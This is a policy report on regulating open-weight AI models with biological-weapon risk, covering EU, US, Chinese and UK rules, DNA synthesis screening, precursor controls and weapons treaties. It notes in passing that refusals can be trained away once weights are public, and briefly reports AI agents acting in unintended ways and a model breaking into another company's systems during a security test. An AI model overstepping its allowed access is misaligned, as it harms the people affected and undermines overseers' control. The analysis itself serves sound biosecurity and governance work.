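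The June directive created a worse version of the problem. For two weeks, Anthropic needed a licence before its own foreign employees could use the models whose safeguards it was trying to repair. Graylin and Rosenwasser say a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at American laboratories, citing a figure that up to 70% of technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents. The directive also applied to foreign evaluators. The British AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, would have needed permission to test them again.

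### Keeping foreign models out

Some US officials have suggested that the administration was about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Technology companies campaigned against the idea. Tech Policy Press agrees with them that a ban would be a mistake, but disagrees that open models should be exempt from safety requirements. It wants developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks.

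Most American companies would probably obey a ban on offering Chinese models, because they have customers and assets to lose. A ban would do much less to stop someone who wanted help with a weapon. That person could use an existing copy or download one from a foreign website, and the ban would be unlikely to deter someone already planning a far more serious crime.

A ban based on where a model comes from would also leave American models available, including Amazon's open-weight Ergo and the more permissive hosted ones. It would exclude a Chinese model with dangerous biology removed and allow an American one without such protection. That makes it a poor way to prevent biological misuse, though it may suit a government that wants to punish distillation.

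A ban would hurt defenders too. Truth on the Market argues for keeping a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model after its break-in. Unless the ban exempted American researchers, they would also find it harder to test Chinese models for dangerous abilities.

A narrower rule could bar companies from hosting or distributing any model that failed a biological safety test, wherever its developer was based. It would still not cover private copies, but it would make the most dangerous models harder to find and, if they were large, harder to run. The government would first have to decide what counts as failing, and the same test would have to apply to American developers.

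## What do the EU, the United States, China and others require before release?

Suppose a developer has tested its new model and cannot rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic training work towards a biological weapon. The model refuses dangerous requests, and the developer plans to publish its weights next month. Training the model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer earns over $500 million a year and has customers in Europe, America and Asia.

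None of the laws below would require an official to approve the publication in advance. The European Union comes closest to being able to forbid it. California would make the developer publish a summary of its risk assessment. China would check the developer's chatbot but probably not the weights, and Britain could only ask to test the model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act reserves its main safety duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed that threshold, which could be months before release. These duties still apply if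 the developer publishes the model's weights. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk.

Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. The code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, would take the developer in the example through five steps:

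1. Assess the risk of chemical and biological attacks, one of four risks that every signatory has to examine.
2. Test the model with techniques at least as good as a likely attacker's. For published weights, that should include training the refusals away.
3. Define measurable levels of dangerous capability and decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable.
4. Release the model only if it is. Otherwise, hold it back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again.
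5. Write a report for the Commission's AI Office that justifies the decision.

The code requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as further training, and to suit the way the developer releases the model. Trained refusals do not meet that standard once the weights are public. If a model is safe enough only because of its refusals, a developer that follows the code cannot publish the weights. The developer could train a new model without the dangerous material, or offer a hosted version first, since the code lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard.

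The developer sets its own risk levels and makes the first judgement. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. These powers come close to letting the Commission forbid publication, provided it acts before anyone downloads the weights.

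The code also requires signatories to protect their model weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. A single foreign release can therefore end this duty for every weaker model in Europe, though developers must still assess biological risk.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. A July amendment postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these powers (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Days before the powers took effect, Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵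 threshold within a few years.

The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks are not enough. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Those incidents involved AI agents acting in unintended ways, not biology. Campaigners and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go further, with its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In the example, the AI Office would have to find the weak point in a developer's biological tests, possibly within weeks, and nobody has yet seen it do this.

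### A biological model that the Act misses

A developer could publish a protein-design model with almost none of these duties. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters.

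Qureshi and colleagues divided the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They did no experiments, describe their ratings as subjective, and cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. EvolutionaryScale also trained the downloadable version without sequences from viruses or listed dangerous agents. The ESM3 case is therefore stronger evidence that the law has a gap than that the model is dangerous.

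The gap arises because a model has to count as "general-purpose" before it can count as having systemic risk. The Act defines general-purpose models by their generality and range of tasks, but leaves open whether many tasks within one science are enough. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should usually qualify, which would include ESM3. But the criteria in the Commission's guidelines are more than 10²³ training operations and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what the rules do not cover.

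Yet the annex that the Commission uses to designate systemic-risk models mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, so the legislators apparently had models that handle them in mind. But the guidelines exclude ESM3 before the annex is applied.

The gap is probably wider than Qureshi and colleagues describe. They say that even the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well over the Commission's first line. A common estimate of training compute is

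operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The downloadable version has 1.4 billion parameters, and training it on the cited 771 billion tokens would have taken about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. That is about 165 times less than the figure EvolutionaryScale reported for its largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The downloadable version therefore seems to fail both of the Commission's tests, and it would still not qualify if only the language test were dropped.

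Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3, or rewrite its non-binding guidelines, and they would prefer it to do both. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to have systemic risk. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls and its planned Biotech Act. In each case, the EU would have to decide how much to ask of small academic groups, which make many of these tools and could not meet duties written for a handful of large companies. Asking them to run a short list of biological tests before publication would be more realistic than asking them to follow the full code.

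### The United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the models were trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3 exceeded the lower threshold, but the downloadable version did not. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary safety review. Few details are public, but Tech Policy Press reported in August that it apparently excludes open-weight models. The developer in the example could therefore avoid the review by choosing the kind of release that is hardest to undo. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would have put the newer model outside the review.

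The government can back the review with the threat of export controls, but these have usually exempted published weights.

State law has filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenues above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It makes no exception for open-weight models. Help that people could find elsewhere in similar form doesn't count, unless the only other source is another AI model, so a developer cannot excuse its own release by pointing to a permissive Chinese model.

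Under SB 53, the developer in the example must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it releases the weights, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It could announce that the model may have crossed the developer's biological threshold and still release the weights.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, so the law would block the release of a model that could help with a biological weapon only if the developer's own framework ruled it out. The developer may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is less than 0.2% of the developer's yearly revenue. The publicity might matter more than the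 penalty, because a developer that admits its model could help with a biological weapon has to explain itself to customers, investors and perhaps later a court.

New York's legislature came closer to a ban in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from chemical and biological weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing amendments that removed the prohibition and made the Act similar to California's law. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

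Trump wants a single national policy to replace state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state duties remain unless Congress or a court removes them. According to Uuk, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. The next Congress is therefore less likely to abolish the state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

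### China

China, unlike the United States, requires official checks before a company releases a public generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, the company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice this covers most chatbots, and officials can delay a launch. To pass the assessment, a service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, according to a 2024 technical document.

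Most of those questions are not about pathogens. The document lists 31 risks, chiefly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. Özcan and colleagues found that the Measures apply to both open and closed models but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies that develop AI without offering it to the public there. The developer in the example would need to register its Chinese chatbot, but if it only posted the weights on a foreign website, it would probably not need to pass an assessment.

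In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that advises developers to leave sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. This safeguard lasts better than any other once a model's weights are published, and American federal policy has no comparable recommendation. A second version of the framework, published in September 2025, warned that extremists could use AI to gain the knowledge to make such weapons. The framework is voluntary, so developers can ignore it without penalty.

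"Weak regulation" is therefore a fairly accurate description of China's rules on publishing weights, though not of its regulation in general. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* points out that China has the most sophisticated internet censorship but also leads the world in distributing models that escape it. American federal regulation is weak by the same standard, because neither government has a binding rule requiring developers to test a model for biological risk before publishing its weights.

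The Chinese government may also have more control over releases than the law gives it. A Chinese company would be unlikely to publish a model against officials' clear wishes, even one the Measures don't cover. Outsiders can't see how often officials express such wishes, so they can't tell whether officials approved a release, tolerated it or never considered it.

Chinese policy could change. In July, Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that analysts expected a regulatory response as Chinese open-weight models caught up. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, thought China might come to see such models as "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". In August, *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, described developers as caught between the EU's demands and possible Chinese limits on sending the most advanced weights abroad.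 Moonshot was still able to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so a Chinese restriction on releasing them would do more against the scenario in this report than any law California could pass. Beijing might impose one for commercial or military reasons unrelated to biology, but the effect on what people elsewhere could download would be much the same.

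### Britain and countries without release duties

The British government promised legislation in 2024. In early 2025, its *Government response on cyber security for AI* repeated the promise of "binding requirements on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful systems, but ministers had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Britain relies instead on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' cooperation. The institute would probably ask the developer in the example for early access, but the developer could refuse, or agree and then ignore the results.

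Britain's institute has had practical influence even though it has no regulation to enforce. It helped test Claude Fable 5's safeguards before release and has recruited specialists from the leading developers, and the chairs of the EU code cited it as a model for hiring. Good testers in a voluntary system can find a danger that too few testers enforcing a legal duty would miss. But a voluntary system works only with developers who are willing to cooperate, and an open-weight developer abroad can refuse without penalty.

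Several other countries have AI developers but impose no comparable duties on them. Canada, the home of Cohere, had a bill on high-impact AI systems, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In May 2025, Japan, where Sakana is based, passed an AI law that lets the government investigate problems and give advice but contains no penalties. The United Arab Emirates funds the Falcon family of open-weight models and has relied on published principles.

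None of these countries would require the developer in the example to test its model for biological risk or report the result to an official. Their developers currently trail the leaders, but the lack of these requirements would matter more if one of those developers caught up through distillation, or if a leading developer moved to one of these countries to avoid stricter rules.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | What the developer must do before publishing | Who could stop it |
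|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026, with a voluntary code | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risk and document the decision | The Commission can ask it to hold back and fine it if it refuses |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and a summary of the risks | Nobody, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks its own framework |
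| New York | RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Nothing yet, then much the same as in California | Nobody |
| US federal government | Voluntary review, apparently without open weights | Nothing | Possibly the Commerce Department, through export controls |
| China | Interim Measures since 2023, with a voluntary safety framework | Register a public chatbot; probably nothing for weights alone | Officials can block the chatbot and put informal pressure on the developer |
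| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | Nothing | Nobody |
| Canada, Japan, United Arab Emirates | Guidance, or a law without penalties | Nothing | Nobody |

### How far the laws reach abroad

A foreign developer with business in Europe has good reason to obey the AI Act. The Commission counts a download as one way of placing a model on the market, wherever the developer is based, and can base fines on the developer's worldwide turnover. Chinese companies could also lose European customers. Huxiu reports that Siemens, for example, has expanded its work with Alibaba and is building Qwen models into its industrial software.

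Even so, no major Chinese developer was among the first to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and Meta refused to sign. In August 2026, the major Chinese developers were also missing from the roughly 190 signatories of a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. A company that does not sign still has the legal duties, but it has to find another way to convince the Commission that it meets them.

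A developer may have no customers, staff or money in Europe and host the weights on a server in its home country. The Act still applies if the model is available in the EU, but the Commission then has no practical way to collect a fine.

A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by excluding Europeans from its licence, as Meta did with some of its Llama models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product takes on the provider's duties. This protects customers of that product, but someone who downloads the model for private use puts nothing on the market and so takes on no such duties.

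The same is true of a person in France who downloads the weights, retrains the model not to refuse and asks it for help with a pathogen. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Working on a biological weapon is a serious crime in France, but the person could get the model's answers without any duty under the AI Act.

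Governments can still regulate the companies that distribute or host models. Tech Policy Press compares a ban on models that fail a safety test to gun control, which doesn't disarm every criminal but still saves lives. The comparison is less reassuring for contagious pathogens, because one determined person with a model from an offshore site could be enough to start an outbreak. Tech Policy Press accepts that American law cannot easily reach those sites and sees cooperation with China as the remedy.

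European governments also have some influence as buyers. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. They could refuse to use any model whose developer had not published the results of a biological test run with the model's refusals removed. But the more European companies depend on Chinese models, the harder it will be for the EU to threaten to exclude one.

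## Once someone has the information, what else stands in the way?

The person in France who has downloaded a model and trained away its refusals still has only text. To hurt anyone, they would have to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work, produce enough of a working agent, deliver it to victims and avoid arrest in the meantime. Production and delivery matter most with a chemical weapon, while laboratory skill matters most with a contagious pathogen. A lack of that skill held back the beginners in Active Site's trial.

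A model helps more at some stages than at others. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of getting through each of the five stages, independently of the others. Their chance of getting through all five is about 3% (0.5⁵). If a model raised the odds to 80% at two stages and left the other three unchanged, the total would rise to 8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model could more than double the danger even though most attempts would still fail. A government that cannot control the model might therefore try to make the other stages harder.

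### A rich group that mostly failed

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo struggled to make effective weapons even though it had far more than information. It had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, members with scientific degrees, companies that bought supplies for it and a purpose-built chemical plant. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its chemists did make a nerve agent, which the cult used in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14. But the plant never produced the quantities the cult wanted, and the agent's poor quality and the crude method of release kept the death toll far lower than it might have been.

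Neither buying materials nor the law was the main obstacle for Aum. Japan had no specific ban on making sarin until the month after the subway attack. Police did not raid the cult's premises until two days after that attack, nine months after the cult had attacked Matsumoto. A lone attacker today would have less money and fewer helpers than Aum, but might have better advice. One case from the 1990s is not enough to show how much difference that advice would have made.

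### Chemicals and equipment

In its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with ingredients from Western companies. In response, Australia brought exporting countries together in 1985. The resulting Australia Group keeps shared lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment, including some machines that make DNA. Each member puts the lists into its own export law. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving a similar sale. This stops a buyer from going to another member instead.

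The group has no treaty, inspectors or penalties. China and Russia are not members, although both have export controls of their own. The arrangement therefore depends on members to enforce the lists and on sellers outside the group to refuse the same buyers.

Export licences also don't cover purchases within a country, so national rules on precursors, the chemicals from which others are made, have to. Those rules can be weak even in a country that regulates AI strictly. Countries that have joined the CWC must control the chemicals it lists, and some go further. In Britain, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons and explosives precursors, and sellers must report suspicious purchases. The United States used to require sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to guard against theft and check staff against a terrorist watchlist, but Congress let that programme lapse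 in July 2023 and had not restored it two years later.

No list can include every toxic chemical, because industry uses many of them in bulk. But a seller can notice a large order that makes no sense for the customer's business. Such signs are rarer in biology, which is one reason biosecurity groups have concentrated on DNA.

### Checks on DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Washington think tank IFP, makes the main case for putting effort into screening. It was written by staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, so they have a stake in the answer. They and their research partners compared more than 200 other points at which someone could intervene,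 including pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for DNA reveals much more about its purpose than an order for glassware.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary nearly everywhere until this autumn. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must check orders above a minimum length, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools, whereas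 the previous framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to close that gap, and bills in both chambers would do so. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June supporting such a law, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that others operate, but the manufacturers were asking for rules on themselves, and those that screen bear costs that their competitors avoid.

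The table combines IFP's count of gene-length DNA suppliers with the rules described by NTI and by Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The entries for the EU, Britain and China describe the situation in about March 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Screening rules | Share of the world's roughly 200 gene-length suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Compulsory for purchases by federally funded researchers, in stages until October 2027; otherwise voluntary | 25% |
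| European Union | Voluntary; a proposed law would bind every supplier, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, and should pass in 2027 | 11% |
| China | No national rule; some of the largest suppliers screen voluntarily | 33% |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Part of the remaining 31% |

Nobody knows exactly what share of synthetic DNA orders is screened. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen, represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 DNA suppliers, only 69 of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Both can be true because a few large companies make much of the DNA, and some small ones may screen without advertising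 it. For an attacker who needs only one willing supplier, the number of companies matters more than their output.

Suppliers that promise to screen do not always do it well. In a published audit that Zakaria and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, shipped material that screening should have stopped. IFP reports that experts hotly debated the audit's methods, but that several unpublished studies also found screening inadequate against determined buyers. IFP's writers worked on one of those studies and reviewed the evidence from two others.

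### Does one careless supplier undo the rest?

Zakaria and colleagues argue that the least strict suppliers set the level of protection, since a buyer can look for a country where screening is weak or absent. IFP disagrees, arguing that screening can work without covering everyone because it can also deter people from ordering and lead the police to those who try. IFP compares it to LoJack, a tracking device hidden in cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did.

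A simplified version of IFP's model makes the disagreement easier to follow. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the share of dangerous orders that a screening supplier catches, and *r* the chance that being caught ends the attempt, through arrest or because the buyer gives up. A buyer who picks suppliers at random gets through on a single try with probability *p* = 1 − *ce*. If the buyer keeps trying until something ends the attempt, the chance of eventual success is

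*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

If *e* = 90% and *r* = 50%, values chosen only for illustration, raising coverage from 10% to 20% reduces the buyer's chance of success from 95% to 90%. The chance falls to 71% at 50% coverage and 44% at 80%. IFP's fuller model follows the same pattern, with almost no benefit from patchy screening and gains that grow quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP sets a target of more than 80% coverage by 2030.

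Two of the other numbers matter as much as coverage. If a refusal has no consequences (*r* = 0), the buyer eventually succeeds at any coverage short of perfect, so reporting flagged orders to the police is essential. And if screening suppliers catch only two orders in 38, as in the audit, the buyer's chance of success at 80% coverage is about 98%. The audit was a demanding test, so the buyer's real chance may be lower, but a screening mandate without testing would not be enough.

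The model also assumes that the buyer cannot tell who screens. A buyer who can identify a supplier that does not screen will succeed whatever the others do, and the LoJack comparison no longer holds, since the thief would know which cars to leave alone. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. Under the new American policy, however, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers so that researchers know where they may buy, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide for research institutions. Some uncertainty remains, because a company missing from the list might still screen, but the policy gives up part of the advantage IFP was counting on.

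### A parcel and a file

If a supplier in country C does not screen its orders, someone in country A can buy from it, just as that person can download a model from country B. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, finds that most states do not explicitly require screening. According to Zakaria and colleagues, researchers in 15 African countries reported that their suppliers did little or no screening, mainly because few governments there had considered the question. Suppliers that skip screening can also be cheaper and faster, which may attract buyers.

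But DNA ordered from a supplier has to be shipped. The supplier needs an address and a payment, the parcel takes days to arrive, and A can inspect it or forbid the purchase. Inspection alone is weak, because customs officers cannot read a sequence by looking at a tube. The supplier's records are more useful because they give investigators a name to look for, whereas a downloaded model may leave no comparable record. Benchtop machines would weaken these controls, since a laboratory that owns one can print DNA without having it shipped. The American policy requires new machines to refuse jobs that a verified screening tool has not approved, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in the news story *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) that it does not cover machines already in use.

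Country A also has more influence over foreign DNA suppliers than over foreign AI developers, because DNA suppliers want to sell there, while a company that gives its model away may need nothing from A. American buyers make 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for American research grants. The present policy covers only federally funded buyers, so it has less influence on foreign suppliers than rules for the whole market would.

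China matters most among the countries that have no rule. If the United States and the EU made screening compulsory for every supplier, they would cover 36% of gene-length suppliers, well short of the 50–60% at which IFP's model begins to show large gains. Adding China would bring the total to 69%. Voluntary screening already fills part of the gap, and two big Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the industry consortium. Still, Western governments have a strong reason to seek an agreement with China on DNA screening, even if they can't get one on AI models.

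None of this protects A from an outbreak that someone starts abroad with B's model and C's DNA.

### Could models erode these barriers too?

Some analysts expect better models to weaken the later barriers as well. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring a weapon when they had a leading model, though the trials did not test laboratory work. Writers at IFP, which helped pay for Active Site's laboratory trial, think that the trial's main finding of no substantial uplift will probably be the last of its kind.

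People can also use AI to evade screening. Researchers showed that protein-design tools from about 2023 could rewrite dangerous sequences so that screening tools missed them. The toolmakers have since issued a fix, and a few harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way did not reliably keep their function when tested. IFP concluded in June that this was not yet the most urgent problem, but by November its authors' employer seemed less sure. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that AI agents and new laboratory techniques have made many current screening methods inadequate without further work. They remain optimistic about the fixes, but accept that screening might one day become weak enough for them to fund other work instead.

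Even so, a better model changes some barriers much more than others. It can explain a failed experiment, but it cannot supply a controlled chemical or erase a supplier's record of a customer. In Anthropic's planning exercises, teams reported that AI helped least with acquiring and producing the material. Controls on materials also apply to people using models that are already public. AI helps suppliers too. In one study that IFP cites, AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate.

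That is a good argument for spending more on screening, but not for neglecting other defenses. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many, because scientists can alter organisms without ordering their DNA from scratch. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. IFP itself considers securing stocks of live pathogens about as important as screening. By its count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA security, so there is room to do more of both.

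### Layered defences

Several groups proposed combinations of defences in 2026. RAND's August report set out nine defences in four classes. According to Axios, these would manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. RAND counts preparation for outbreaks as deterrence, reasoning that an attacker has less to gain from attacking a country that can contain the disease. The Belfer Center gives more weight to what happens after a release, with chapters on detecting an outbreak, identifying who caused it, responding and recovering.

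Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each stop half of all attempts independently, one attempt in eight gets through. But the same skill and funding may get a group past all three, and a model that gives good advice on several stages at once would have a similar effect. Zakaria and colleagues add that a buyer free to choose among countries can find the weak spot in each layer. More than one attempt in eight is therefore likely to get through.

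Some layers of defence also depend more than others on other countries. ScholarPeer reports that several of RAND's nine defences weaken if the United States acts alone, probably including controls on information and materials. A country can detect outbreaks in its own cities or stockpile masks and vaccines whatever other governments do, and those measures work regardless of which model or supplier the attacker used. However, they take a long time to build. RAND expects the hardest defences to take more than four years, while downloadable models trail the best hosted ones by months.

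RAND also proposes that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs, because a pattern may be visible only when the signs are combined. When someone uses a downloaded model, a DNA order may be the first sign anyone else can see. If the supplier is Chinese and the buyer American, someone has to pass the warning from China to the United States, and Mehta and Hopkins caution that mistrust between the two governments can prevent this.

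## What do the chemical and biological weapons treaties already require?

Suppose a person in country A makes a chemical or biological weapon with help from a model that a company in country B published. A's government could accuse B of violating the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) or UN Security Council Resolution 1540 by letting the company publish the model. Since 2004, the resolution has required every state to keep such weapons and related technology from non-state actors, meaning people and groups that do not act for a government. None of these texts mentions AI, and no court or treaty body has decided whether they cover it. Based on their wording, A would have a weak case under the BWC and the resolution, and a somewhat better one under the CWC.

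All three place their duties on states, and international law usually treats a company's acts as the government's own only if the government directed or controlled them. Country A would therefore have to show that country B's government failed in a duty to regulate. A's case would be easier if the model came from a government laboratory.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article III of the BWC, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, contains two bans with different limits. The first forbids states to transfer certain items "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes individuals. But it covers only the items in Article I: agents and toxins with no peaceful justification, and weapons or equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A general-purpose model is none of these. The second forbids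 states to assist, encourage or induce others "in any way" to make or acquire the banned items. That could include advice from a model, but the only recipients listed are states, groups of states and international organisations, so neither ban covers a model that helps a lone attacker or a cult.

The BWC's members may have broadened Article III through later agreements. They hold a review conference roughly every five years, and under the general law of treaties their agreed interpretations count. Past conferences have agreed that Article III covers recipients at the international, national and subnational levels. This may refer only to the transfer ban, which already covered every recipient, so it may not have broadened the article. The conferences have also agreed that Article I applies to new developments in every relevant science. A pathogen designed with AI is therefore as illegal as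 any other, but the agreement does not make the model that designed it a weapon.

Article IV is more promising for A. It obliges each member to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the making and keeping of biological weapons in its territory or anywhere under its control. A state that made it a crime to produce these weapons but ignored an obvious way of producing them would arguably not be preventing it. The International Court of Justice interpreted the duty to prevent genocide this way in a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia. It held that a state must use the means reasonably available to it once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk, although it does not have to succeed. If the same standard applies to Article IV, B would have to act if a credible test showed that a model gave serious uplift.

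Article IV obliges B to prevent weapons-making in places that B controls, but the attacker is in A, so the duty to stop the attacker falls on A. A's argument is stronger if it points to people in B who could misuse the same model, because B has to guard against them. Developers can't publish one set of weights for foreigners and keep another for domestic use, so if B protected itself by requiring them to leave dangerous material out of training, it would protect A too.

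### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Under Article I of the CWC, a state may not assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. "Anyone" includes individuals, so the CWC does not share the BWC's gap on helping them. Article VII then requires each member to prohibit people and companies in its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to back this with criminal law. The attacker's location matters less here, because the company gives its assistance from B.

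B's best defence concerns what the company knew. A company that publishes a general model for everyone does not know of any particular plot, and criminal law seldom treats someone who sells a useful product to the public as an accomplice. The American law that carries out the CWC makes it a crime to assist any person with a chemical weapon, but only if the helper acts knowingly. (The corresponding law on biological weapons refers to assisting "a foreign state or any organization", so it has much the same gap as the BWC.)

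The defence is weaker for a company that tested its model, found that it gave serious help with making weapons, and published the model anyway. It would know that someone might use the model for a weapon, though not who or when. The case under the CWC depends largely on whether this general knowledge is enough, and courts in different countries could disagree.

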